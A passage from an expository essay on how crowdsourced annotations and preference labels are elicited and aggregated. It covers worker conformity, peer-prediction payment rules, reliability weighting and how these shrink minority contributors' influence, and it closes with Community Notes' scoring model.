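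The two figures are compatible, because a worker who deals with dozens of requesters will probably meet one who rejects a lot. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which other requesters use as a filter. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers said they worry about this rate and resent automatic or unexplained rejections. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) reports that workers tend to judge ambiguous items from the requester's standpoint.

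In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 Mechanical Turk workers each label 30 tweets for sexist or misogynistic hate speech. They also interviewed nine other workers for about 45 minutes each, while the workers shared their screens and talked through their decisions. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because many requesters refuse to pay for batches on subjective grounds. Another followed requesters' definitions of hate speech without always agreeing with them, but said that some things were worth getting in trouble for. A third felt that long experience on the platform gave them some power to take their own stance.

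These workers were trying to match the requester's instructions, not a majority of their peers. All nine had completed over 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, so the interviews leave out workers whose rates had fallen lower. The pressure also did not produce uniform answers. The 109 annotators agreed only slightly on which tweets were hateful, scoring about 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

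The same study found that workers who scored higher on a questionnaire about moral integrity agreed less with the experts' labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching the experts required workers to suppress their own values. But those workers also labelled more tweets as hateful, which may be a simpler explanation. The experts had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful, so flagging more tweets would tend to lower a worker's agreement with them.

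*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) provides evidence of people deliberately following the majority. Miceli and Posada studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents, 55 interviews with workers, managers and requesters, and their own observations. Some instructions threatened workers with bans and non-payment for "low quality responses". The platform workers they interviewed said algorithms often banned them from tasks, and a ban could also cost them money they had already earned.

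One scoring method they describe is close to output agreement. An algorithm compares a worker's answer with those of peers and assumes that the most common answer is correct. Many workers' groups circulated guides to help members stay with the majority and keep their accuracy scores high. The researchers based their account of the algorithm on interviews and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk, not on access to the platforms' software. They recruited interviewees through workers' groups on social media, so these interviewees were probably more likely than most workers to have seen such guides.

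*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, says annotators "frequently report" that requesters frown on subjectivity and reject work because of it. It cites the study with nine interviews and one other paper for this, so the review adds little evidence about how common the problem is. None of these studies measured how many answers workers changed, but Community Notes provides some quantitative evidence on conformity among volunteers.

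### Asking people what others would say

Output agreement gives people a reason to report what they expect others to say. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) tested asking people directly for that expectation to reduce political bias in labels. The study recruited 1,590 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and showed them short statements on topics such as abortion and the minimum wage. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each statement was an argument, from 0 to 1. They then gave a range in which they expected the average rating from other participants to fall.

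In the first experiment, 1,260 participants estimated the average for a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans. The main analysis used two statements with a Democratic slant and two with a Republican slant.

| Statements | Gap between the parties' median ratings | Gap between their median estimates of others |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic slant | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Republican slant | 0.14 | 0.01 |

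Half of these participants could earn a bonus for narrow, accurate ranges, but the bonus made no notable difference. In the second experiment, 330 people estimated each party's average separately, and the gaps between the parties again fell to 0.01.

The estimates were less divided than the ratings, but they weren't always accurate. For the statements with a Democratic slant, the average rating was around 0.7, but participants underestimated how much Republicans would see them as arguments, which pulled the estimates towards 0.5. Even so, when the researchers drew random samples of fewer than 19 annotators per statement, the estimates came closer than the ratings to the full group's average rating. When the sample came from only one party, this advantage lasted for larger samples.

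This is useful to an operator who wants an average and can afford only a few annotators. It is much less useful to one who wants to know how opinion is spread, because the estimates varied far less than the ratings. For example, Democrats' ratings of the Republican statements had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for their estimates. The experiment also had favourable conditions. The researchers chose statements that had divided the parties in a pilot study, and they told participants the political make-up of the group. An annotator trying to match an unknown peer would have to guess that make-up.

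Asking contributors for both their own rating and an estimate of other people's ratings lets the operator see what they think and whether they believe others disagree. But contributors still have a reason to misreport if their pay depends on matching a peer.

### Paying more for rare answers

One fix is to divide the payment for a match by the answer's share of the batch. In the example with X and Y, a match on Y pays 1/0.3, or 3.33, and a match on X pays 1/0.7, or 1.43. Somebody who prefers Y expects 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, for answering honestly and 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, for reporting X. Somebody who prefers X expects 1.06 for answering honestly and 0.86 for reporting Y, so both now do best by telling the truth.

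The operator has to use current reports to calculate how common each answer is. If it kept using the old figure of 30% for Y, contributors could all agree to report Y and collect 3.33 every time. With up-to-date figures, Y would account for every answer and a match would pay only 1, which is less than the honest average of 1.14.

The smallest minorities don't get the extra money. On pairs where only 20% of people prefer Y, those people earn an average of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, while those who prefer X earn 1.14. People who prefer Y make up the difference on the other pairs, where they are in the majority and earn 2. Answering honestly has the higher expected payment because people don't know which kind of pair they have when they answer.

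A contributor who does know may still want to misreport. Suppose someone has learned from experience that only 20% of people share their taste for bluntness on one topic. They expect to be paid 0.67 for reporting Y and 1.14 for reporting X. Dividing by rarity protects people who prefer Y only if they expect more than 30% of their peers to report it.

### Asking for a prediction as well

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each contributor for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The *information score* for answer $k$ is

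$$\ln\left(\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of contributors who gave the answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share they predicted on average (a geometric average). If 30% choose Y when the average prediction was 20%, each of them scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)$, or +0.41. The 70% who choose X, against a prediction of 80%, score $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so that people have a reason to take them seriously.

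The rule rewards surprise, not being in a minority. If people had predicted 35% for Y, the same 30% would score −0.15.

Contributors earn more by answering honestly because people partly judge others by themselves. In the running example, those who prefer Y expect 40% of their peers to choose Y, while those who prefer X expect only 26% to do so. Anyone who prefers Y therefore has reason to expect the average prediction for Y to be too low. The table compares what contributors can expect to earn under three rules when everyone else is honest and the group is large.

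| Rule | Prefers Y, reports Y | Prefers Y, reports X | Prefers X, reports X | Prefers X, reports Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Payment divided by how common the answer is | 1.33 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| Information score | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, since an operator can rescale the payments or add a constant to them.

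### Shared beliefs and varied populations

These calculations assume that contributors begin with the same beliefs and update them in the same way. The Bayesian truth serum needs this assumption, although the operator doesn't have to know what the beliefs are. It also needs many people to answer each question, which Dasgupta and Ghosh consider too expensive for paid annotation. A later version works with as few as three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that contributors can all earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer, so honest answers can earn less.

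Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published an earlier method in 2005 that asks contributors only for an answer. The operator converts that answer into a forecast of what a peer will say and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, the operator forecasts a 40% chance that the peer will report Y if the contributor reports Y, and a 26% chance if the contributor reports X. This makes honesty an equilibrium, but the operator must know the contributors' shared beliefs to choose the right forecasts.

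Witkowski and Parkes explain in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* why past ratings don't solve this. If people rated honestly without the payment rule, the rule wasn't needed, and if they didn't, the operator can't learn the right beliefs from their ratings.

Luck also affects pay, since a careful contributor may be compared with a careless one. In *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar and Horvitz (2012) reduce this problem by paying people according to how well their answer predicts the consensus the system would reach without them. They restrict the method to tasks with correct answers and assume that the operator's model of how people answer is accurate and known to everyone.

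People who hold minority views may well have different beliefs about their peers, and this limits what any payment rule can do. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Radanovic and Faltings about *minimal* mechanisms, which ask people for their answers but not their beliefs. No such mechanism can give everyone in a varied population a strict incentive to be honest unless the operator knows how each person's judgments are distributed.

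Suppose Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but both expect 40% of their peers to report Y. If payment depends only on the reports, Ana and Ben expect the same payment as each other for any given report. If they expect one report to pay more, one of them expects to earn more by lying, and if they expect both reports to pay the same, neither expects to earn more by being honest.

Asking people to predict others' answers can reveal which answer they prefer themselves. Witkowski and Parkes ask each person to predict a peer's answer before seeing the item and again afterwards, and reward accurate predictions. Suppose Ben's estimate of the chance that a peer will choose Y rises from 35% to 40% when he sees the responses, while Ana's falls from 45% to 40%. The operator can infer that Ben prefers Y and Ana prefers X, even though their final estimates are the same. The method would also work for people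 who think their view is unpopular, such as someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 8%. However, it handles only questions with two possible answers, and contributors have to make a prediction before they have seen what they are judging.

### Using many tasks per person

An operator can instead learn about people from their answers to many tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose paying two people for agreeing on a task, minus the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person gives each answer on other tasks.

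In the example, two honest contributors agree 64% of the time when they judge the same pair. When they judge different pairs, their answers match 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of the time. Honesty therefore earns the difference, 0.06 per pair. Someone who always reports X agrees with an honest peer 70% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. If everyone always reports X, they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and again earn nothing.

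This removes the main incentive to conform. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays contributors more, even when they differ in ability. Their proof covers tasks with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and assumes that anyone who makes an effort is right at least half the time.

Differences in taste may not fit that assumption. Suppose a contributor's honest answers match a typical peer's on 40% of pairs, although we would expect 50% by chance, given how often each of them chooses each answer. The contributor loses 0.1 per pair by answering honestly and could gain 0.1 by reversing every answer. Agarwal and colleagues expect the method to work despite most realistic differences between people when there are two possible answers, but not when there are more.

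Their own method sorts people into clusters according to how they answer, then learns how answers in one cluster relate to answers in another. In their example, students grade one another's essays. An "accurate" group grades well, an "extremal" group uses only the top and bottom grades, and a "contrarian" group gives good grades to bad essays and bad grades to good ones. The operator might learn to reward an extremal student's A when an accurate student gives the same essay a B, or when a contrarian gives it an E. In the same way, a contributor with unusual tastes could earn money for disagreeing with a peer as others in the contributor's cluster usually do.

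Learning about clusters takes far fewer reports than learning about every pair of people, but the guarantee is only approximate, so a dishonest strategy might still earn slightly more than honesty. The error depends partly on how similar the people within each cluster are, and it was small on eight sets of real crowdsourced labels, even with relatively few clusters. A minority too small to form its own cluster would get less protection because the operator would group its members with people who answer differently from them.

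Some dishonest equilibria can survive even with many tasks. Goel and Faltings note that if all contributors swap the labels, reporting X when they prefer Y and Y when they prefer X, they can earn as much as they would by being honest. A few tasks with known answers can rule this out. Goel and Faltings give such tasks to a small number of workers, estimate those workers' accuracy, and then estimate everyone else's from the tasks these workers share with others. Operators can also estimate reliability without known answers, but they usually do so to decide how much weight to give each person.

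### Honest answers without influence

These repairs can make it worthwhile for someone who prefers Y to say so, but they don't determine what the operator does with the answer.

If everyone in the example is honest and the operator takes a majority vote among a large group, Y wins on the quarter of pairs where 60% of people prefer it. This improves on output agreement, under which X could win every time. X still wins on the other pairs, where the 20% who prefer Y have no effect on the result. The operator could pay them generously for their honesty and still train the reward model on labels that don't reflect their preference.

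Honest reports make it possible to keep the minority's view, because an operator can't aim for a 70/30 split if everyone has reported X. But the operator also has to keep all the reports and combine them in a way that gives the 30% some weight.

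## Weighting contributors by their track record

Once an operator has honest reports, an obvious way to combine them is to give more weight to people who have been right more often. The case for this is strongest when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it does for election forecasts and many questions about whether a dose of medicine is safe.

### The best weights when there is a right answer

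In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a group, now known as Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each person picks the correct one with the same probability, independently of everyone else. If that probability is above one half, a majority vote's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, when people are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three people and about 98% of the time with 101. When people are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

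Contributors differ in ability, so giving them equal votes can make a group less accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of five in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better two alone. But if the better two have three votes each and the others have one, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The better two decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

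The best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

To see why, suppose X and Y are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A vote for X from someone who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in favour of X by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for Y divides them by the same amount. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the group should choose X whenever the weights behind X add up to more than the weights behind Y.

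With natural logarithms, someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A person who is right half the time gets zero. Anyone who is right less often than that gets a negative weight, because their choice of X is evidence for Y.

A person's weight depends only on their accuracy, so an operator can calculate it once and use it in any group. Their power to change the result also depends on who else is voting. In a group of three who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, an ordinary majority vote becomes the best rule.

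This is a good argument for unequal influence, and the people whose votes count for less have reason to accept it. The three weaker members of the group of five presumably want a safe dose as much as the other two do, and they are more likely to get one under unequal weights. They also keep some influence, and removing them would lower the group's accuracy from 92.7% to 90%.

### When agreement is worth less than it looks

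Multiplying the odds is valid only if people's errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting doesn't ensure this, because people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence or have learned the same way of thinking. Such common causes usually make people right or wrong together.

Suppose a nurse who is right 80% of the time disagrees with four people who are each right 60% of the time. The nurse's weight is 1.39 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62, so the formula favors their answer, with a 56% chance of being right. But if all four took their answer from the same website, they provide only one person's worth of evidence. Their combined weight should then be 0.41, and the nurse has a 73% chance of being right.

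Weights based on individual accuracy can't correct for this, since all four people are right 60% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members' errors are related, finding the best rule within each bloc, and weighting the blocs by their accuracy. A dissenter with a separate source of information can therefore deserve more influence than their own record suggests.

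### How the least accurate person can help the most

This is clearer with estimates of a quantity. Suppose the true value is 100, four people estimate 120, one estimates 60, and the operator takes the average. The results with and without different people are as follows.

| Who is included | Average estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 108 | 64 |
| Everyone except the person who said 60 | 120 | 400 |
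| Everyone except one person who said 120 | 105 | 25 |

The dissenter is the least accurate of the five, missing by 40 while the others each miss by 20. Yet removing the dissenter makes the average's squared error more than six times as large, because the other four all err in the same direction and the dissenter errs in the opposite one. Removing one of those four reduces the squared error.

This follows from an identity that the social scientist Scott Page made well known as the diversity prediction theorem. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $x_i$ person $i$'s estimate and $\bar{x}$ the average. Each person's error has two parts:

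$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta)$$

If we square both sides and average over everyone, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. In the example, the average individual squared error is (4 × 400 + 1,600)/5, or 640. The diversity is (4 × 144 + 2,304)/5, or 576. The difference is 64, as in the table.

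The identity requires almost no assumptions. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the estimates need not be independent, and the appendix to *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) describes the relationship as equivalent to the definition of sample variance. Because the identity assumes so little, it also guarantees little. According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), it ensures only that the crowd's squared error is never greater than the average individual squared error, and the crowd can still do worse than most of its members.

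More diversity also doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls it a basic mathematical error to conclude that it does, since average individual error can rise along with diversity. If the dissenter had said 180 instead of 60, the diversity would still be 576, because both numbers are 60 away from the others' answer. But the average individual squared error would be 1,600 and the crowd's would be 1,024. The dissenter's answer of 60 helps only because it offsets the majority's error, and an operator can't tell whether dissent does this without knowing the true value.

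### Weighting forecasters by what they add

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) uses this idea to weight forecasters. The method scores the crowd's average forecast for each event from 0 to 100, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 75. A forecaster's contribution is their leave-one-out value, the crowd's score with them minus its score without them, averaged over the events they forecast. For future events, the operator ignores everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

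Suppose four people give an event a 30% chance and a dissenter gives it 80%, which raises the average from 30% to 40%. If the event happens, the crowd scores 64 instead of 51, so the dissenter's contribution is +13. If it doesn't, the crowd scores 84 instead of 91, and the contribution is −7. Over many such events, the dissenter comes out ahead if more than 35% of them happen, even if the 80% forecast is much too high.

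Budescu and Chen expected contributions to identify good forecasters better than individual accuracy does. Forecasts tend to be highly correlated, so on many events nearly everybody does well or nearly everybody does badly, and individual scores don't separate forecasters much. A contribution is large when somebody is right and most of the crowd is wrong.

They tested the method on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in areas such as politics, business and military affairs between July 2010 and January 2012. The method did better than an unweighted average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The researchers replicated the result with professional economic forecasts covering 53 quarters. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

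This is good evidence that a track record can reward useful dissent, although the method could fail badly in a small group. In the example with estimates of 120 and 60, each of the four people who said 120 has a negative contribution, because removing any one of them makes the crowd more accurate. If an operator dropped all four before another question of the same kind, only the dissenter would remain and the squared error would rise from 64 to 1,600. The same problem arose when leave-one-out was applied to the two nurses who reported the same unsafe dose. It is much less likely in a crowd of hundreds with varied opinions.

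Paying people by contribution could also encourage them to exaggerate. Suppose one person believes an event has a 50% chance while four others say 30%. Honestly reporting 50% moves the average to 34%. Reporting 100% moves it to 44%, closer to what the person believes, and raises their expected contribution from 1.4 to 3.6 points. The only explicit incentive on the volunteers' website was a leaderboard based on participation and accuracy, so the study doesn't show how much people would exaggerate if their weight or pay depended on their contribution.

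### Paying people who are right when the group is wrong

*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026), a theoretical study, takes the idea further by paying individuals nothing when the group is right. It simulates about 10,000 individuals who repeatedly predict whether an outcome will be +1 or −1. Each individual bases its opinion on one of several factors that affect the outcome. Individuals occasionally copy others who have earned more, so the payment rule determines which opinions spread.

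Paying individuals for their own accuracy works badly, because they all end up watching the single most informative factor and the group loses everything it could have learned from the others. The alternative, which the researchers call feedback, pays individual $A$

$$\pi_A = Y_A\,(Y - \hat{Y})$$

where $Y_A$ is the individual's opinion, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ is the group's prediction. If the group is right, the term in brackets is zero and nobody earns anything. If the group is wrong, those who disagreed with it gain and those who agreed with it lose. Under this rule, simulated populations reach nearly perfect accuracy on problems where the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the factors.

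On more complicated problems they do no better than guessing. Wang and his co-authors prove that a single round of voting can't solve such problems under any payment rule in their model. They therefore divide the population into groups that each vote, and then take a vote among the groups. They also add a condition to the payment, called marginal feedback, under which individuals gain or lose only when removing their opinion or counting it twice could change their group's verdict. With 101 groups, the populations were right 92% to 97% of the time on four test problems with two factors. Harder problems needed more layers. On one with six factors, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers of voting, 87% with three and 90% with four.

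The pivotal condition can leave small minorities with no reward for being right. Suppose the population has made a wrong prediction and everyone's opinion has the same strength. In a group of five that split three to two, every member is pivotal, so those who were right gain and those who were wrong lose. If the group split four to one, nobody is pivotal and the lone dissenter gets nothing for being right. The three contributors who preferred Y would also get nothing in a group of ten. Plain feedback would reward all of these dissenters.

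The study consists of proofs and simulations, and the individuals it models have no stake in the outcome. The researchers leave open what happens in groups whose members prefer one result before they see any evidence. Like Budescu and Chen's method, the payment requires someone to find out the true outcome.

### Estimating reliability without the answers

Preference data usually come with no such outcome. Shapley and Grofman suggested that, where no choice is correct, one could define the correct choice as whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. The log-odds weights then measure how well each person's answer predicts the majority's. But the operator has only the answers of the contributors who took part, and has to use them to estimate both the majority view and each person's reliability.

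The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard way to do so in 1979. The operator starts with a provisional answer to every item, such as the majority's, and estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones. The operator then recalculates how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to people who seem more reliable, and uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. This general technique is called expectation-maximisation.

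Suppose the method starts by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time. When seven people choose X and three choose Y, X has four more votes, so the odds that X is correct are $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30 to 1. The method then credits each person who chose X with 97% of a correct answer and each person who chose Y with 3%.

Weighting contributors by their track record works well when each item has a correct answer. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 annotators who sorted products. Five were right 85% to 97% of the time, five 58% to 72%, and two at most half the time. Dawid and Skene's method estimates how reliable each annotator is without being given any correct answers. With three, five or seven votes per item, it recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote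 did.

The same calculation gives contributors a reason to conform if they want their future votes to count. Hao and Duan (2026) prove this for a simple version of the method in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. If nine of ten people have reported X and the method assumes that everyone is 70% accurate, the tenth person gets almost full credit for reporting X but only about 0.1% of full credit for reporting Y. Weighting by agreement therefore creates the same incentive problem as paying for agreement, even if everyone is paid the same amount.

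### When the difference is one of values

Now suppose that everyone reports honestly and works carefully, but 30% of people have different values from the rest. The two groups want the same answer on 60% of questions and opposite answers on the other 40%. Everyone mistakenly gives the answer they don't want 5% of the time. There are enough contributors that the majority label always matches what the 70% want.

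People in the majority match that label 95% of the time. People in the minority also match it 95% of the time on the questions where the groups agree, but on the others they match it only when they make a slip. Their overall accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

The log-odds weights are therefore $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, for each person in the majority and $\ln(0.59/0.41)$, or 0.36, for each person in the minority. The minority's share of the total weight is

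$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.36}{0.3 \times 0.36 + 0.7 \times 2.94} \approx 0.05$$

The minority's influence falls from 30% to about 5%, although its members are as careful as everyone else. A contributor who shares the majority's values but carelessly gets 41% of questions wrong would receive the same weight as a minority member.

The logarithm accounts for much of the drop. If the operator weighted people in direct proportion to their accuracy, the minority would keep 21% of the influence. The log-odds formula lowers that share because it gives a person who is right 59% of the time only slightly more weight than a coin toss, which would be correct if they made independent errors on every question.

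Weighting would badly mislead an operator who tries to preserve the spread of opinion. On a question that divides the groups, the minority's preferred answer gets 32% of the unweighted votes, including some cast by majority members by mistake. After weighting, its share is just under 10%, and half of that comes from those mistaken votes.

The low weights can also make the results less accurate on questions where everyone wants the same thing. Almost a fifth of randomly drawn three-person panels would have two minority members and one majority member. With an ordinary majority vote, such a panel gets an uncontested question wrong 0.7% of the time. With log-odds weights, the majority member outvotes the other two, so the panel is wrong 5% of the time. The operator discards good evidence from the minority members on shared questions because they disagree with the majority on other ones.

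Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer. Suppose people are asked whether posts are offensive, the majority finds half of them offensive, and every disagreement is over a post that only the minority finds offensive. The method estimates that minority members flag many posts that the majority accepts. It then counts "acceptable" from a minority member as fairly strong evidence, with a weight of 1.53, and "offensive" as weak evidence, with a weight of 0.21. An "offensive" vote from a majority member has a weight of 2.94. Separate error rates make the minority's answers more useful for predicting what the majority thinks, but the minority's objections still count for very little.

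These weights are suitable if the operator's goal is to predict the majority's view, since people who disagree with the majority on 40% of questions are poor guides to it. But it would be a mistake to call the weights a measure of competence, or to use them in a system that claims to represent everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, jury theorems need a standard of correctness that is independent of who takes part and how the group combines their votes. A majority label computed from the contributors' own votes doesn't meet that condition.

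### Adding and subtracting points for agreement

Some operators use much simpler weights. Beskorovainyi describes a rule from a production system that sorts items on shop receipts into the categories of a consumer price index. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each item, people who agreed with the weighted consensus gain 0.1 and people who disagreed lose 0.1, within limits of 0 and 2. The weights therefore measure only agreement with the consensus, which nobody checks against anything else.

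In the simulation, this rule performed exactly as well as an unweighted majority vote when each item had three votes, less than one point better with five, and about two points better with seven. Anyone who agrees with the consensus more than half the time has a weight that gradually rises to the maximum. The median final weight was 2.0 both for the experts and for the annotators who were right only 58% to 72% of the time, so the weighted vote was close to an ordinary one. Beskorovainyi calls this a negative result and concludes that the rule is defensible for keeping an auditable score for each person but isn't statistically optimal.

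Every item in that simulation has one true label, so the simulation doesn't cover differences in values. But the rule is simple enough to apply to the 30% minority, and its statistical weakness protects them. The table shows the minority's share of the total weight once the additive weights have settled, assuming that the majority always determines the consensus.

| Questions on which the groups differ | Minority's agreement with the majority label | Minority's influence, log-odds weights | Minority's influence, additive weights |
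|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 77% | 15% | 30% |
| 40% | 59% | 5% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 18% |
| 60% | 41% | Negative | 5% |

Under the additive rule, people can disagree with the majority quite often and lose almost no influence, but their influence collapses once they disagree more than about half the time. The rule is poor at detecting moderate dissent for the same reason that it is poor at telling experts from mediocre annotators. If agreement is the only evidence available, the operator can't easily make the rule better at identifying experts without also making it penalize moderate dissent.

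In the production system, a trained model for a product category can also vote once it passes a quality check. It starts with a weight of 1 and gains or loses points in the same way as the human annotators. Beskorovainyi warns that the model could reinforce its own errors and suggests capping its weight and sending some items only to humans, but does not test either measure. On questions of value, a model trained on majority labels would give the majority an extra vote.

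### Truthful reports about outcomes that can be checked

Hao and Duan's own scheme is for preference labels that developers use to fine-tune language models. Workers report how likely one of two responses is to be better. The platform trains the model on the weighted average of their reports and later updates the weights. Although the labels are called preferences, every question in this setting has an answer that somebody can check. For example, one response says a road is congested, the other says it is clear, and the platform eventually receives data from sensors under the road. The outcome is the road's verified state, not the workers' consensus.

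Checking reports against the outcome doesn't by itself make people honest. Suppose a worker believes there is a 60% chance of congestion. The platform gives a weight of 1 to a report within 0.2 of the outcome (which is 0 or 1), a weight of 0.5 to one within 0.5, and no weight otherwise. An honest report of 60% has an expected weight of 0.3, while a report of 80% has an expected weight of 0.6.

Hao and Duan instead multiply each worker's weight after every round by

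$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{average squared error})$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that sets how fast weights change. The worker who believes 60% now expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.28 from reporting 80%. Since any report other than the worker's real belief raises the expected error, honesty gives the highest expected weight. Hao and Duan prove this for workers who care only about their total weight over time. It doesn't cover people who also care which answer wins.

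They also prove that the platform's accuracy approaches that of the best single worker. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that worker's by at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. For five workers and 500 rounds, the bound averages 0.12 per round, and this average shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In a simulation of that size, the most accurate worker ended up with over 90% of the total weight.

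The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to detect whether a radio channel was busy. They used reports from simulated strategic workers, which were based on real radio measurements. Their method outperformed five other ways of combining the reports, including expectation-maximisation and the median.

Matching the best single worker is a less ambitious goal than finding the best combination, and pursuing it can remove useful dissent even when the answer is known. In the example with a true value of 100, the person who said 60 has a squared error of 1,600, compared with 400 for each of the others. If this pattern continued, a rule that lowers weights in proportion to individual squared error would push the dissenter's weight towards zero. The crowd's squared error would rise from 64 to 400, which still matches the best individual and so satisfies the guarantee.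 Budescu and Chen's measure would have given the dissenter credit for improving the average.

Hao and Duan propose their scheme only for settings where the operator can verify outcomes, and they note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such a check. An operator might still treat the majority label as the verified outcome. Suppose seven contributors belong to the majority in the earlier example and three to the minority, and everybody answers with a plain 0 or 1. The average squared error is 0.05 for the majority and 0.41 for the minority. With the value of $\alpha$ that Hao and Duan recommend for ten workers and 500 rounds, the minority's influence would fall from 30% to 4% after 100 rounds, and to about four parts in a million by the end. The minority's weights would keep shrinking for as long as the disagreement lasted, whereas log-odds weights settle at a fixed level once the operator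 has measured everyone's accuracy.

The proof that the scheme tolerates some verification errors wouldn't help, because it assumes that the errors occur at random, independently of what workers report, as when a road sensor occasionally fails. But a majority label depends on what the other workers report, so it goes against the minority on the same kinds of questions every time.

Hao and Duan also analyse a version for platforms that can ask only one worker in each round. The platform picks the worker at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. In a simulation with five workers, it was choosing the most accurate one nearly 80% of the time after 2,500 rounds. Contributors with low weights are therefore seldom asked at all, rather than just having less influence over an average.

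## What happened when Community Notes tied standing to the final outcome

The argument that scoring people by agreement makes them conform has so far relied mostly on theory, simulations and interviews with workers. Community Notes lets researchers check it against the behaviour of a large group of volunteers. In September 2022, Twitter began letting new contributors write notes only after enough of their ratings had matched the notes' eventual outcomes. The platform publishes its ratings and scoring code, so researchers can rerun the system and see what changed.

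### How a note reaches the public

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors rate one another's notes Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). A note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. If its status changes to "Helpful", everyone can see it under the post. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that only 43,782 of 437,396 notes (10%) had ever appeared publicly.

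A note's status depends on a model that predicts each rating. *Auditing the Auditors* gives its core as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $h_u$ is how lenient rater $u$ is, and $i_n$ is how helpful people in general find note $n$. The last term multiplies the rater's position, $f_u$, by the note's position, $g_n$. The software learns these positions from who tends to agree with whom, not from anyone's stated politics. The product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

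The software fits all these numbers to the ratings together, with a penalty for large values. According to Chuai and her co-authors, the penalty is five times heavier on leniency and helpfulness than on positions. The model therefore attributes ratings to the two sides' tastes where it can, and a note's helpfulness reflects only the support that those tastes leave unexplained. In the version that *Auditing the Auditors* describes, a note becomes Helpful if its helpfulness, $i_n$, is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it is below −0.05.

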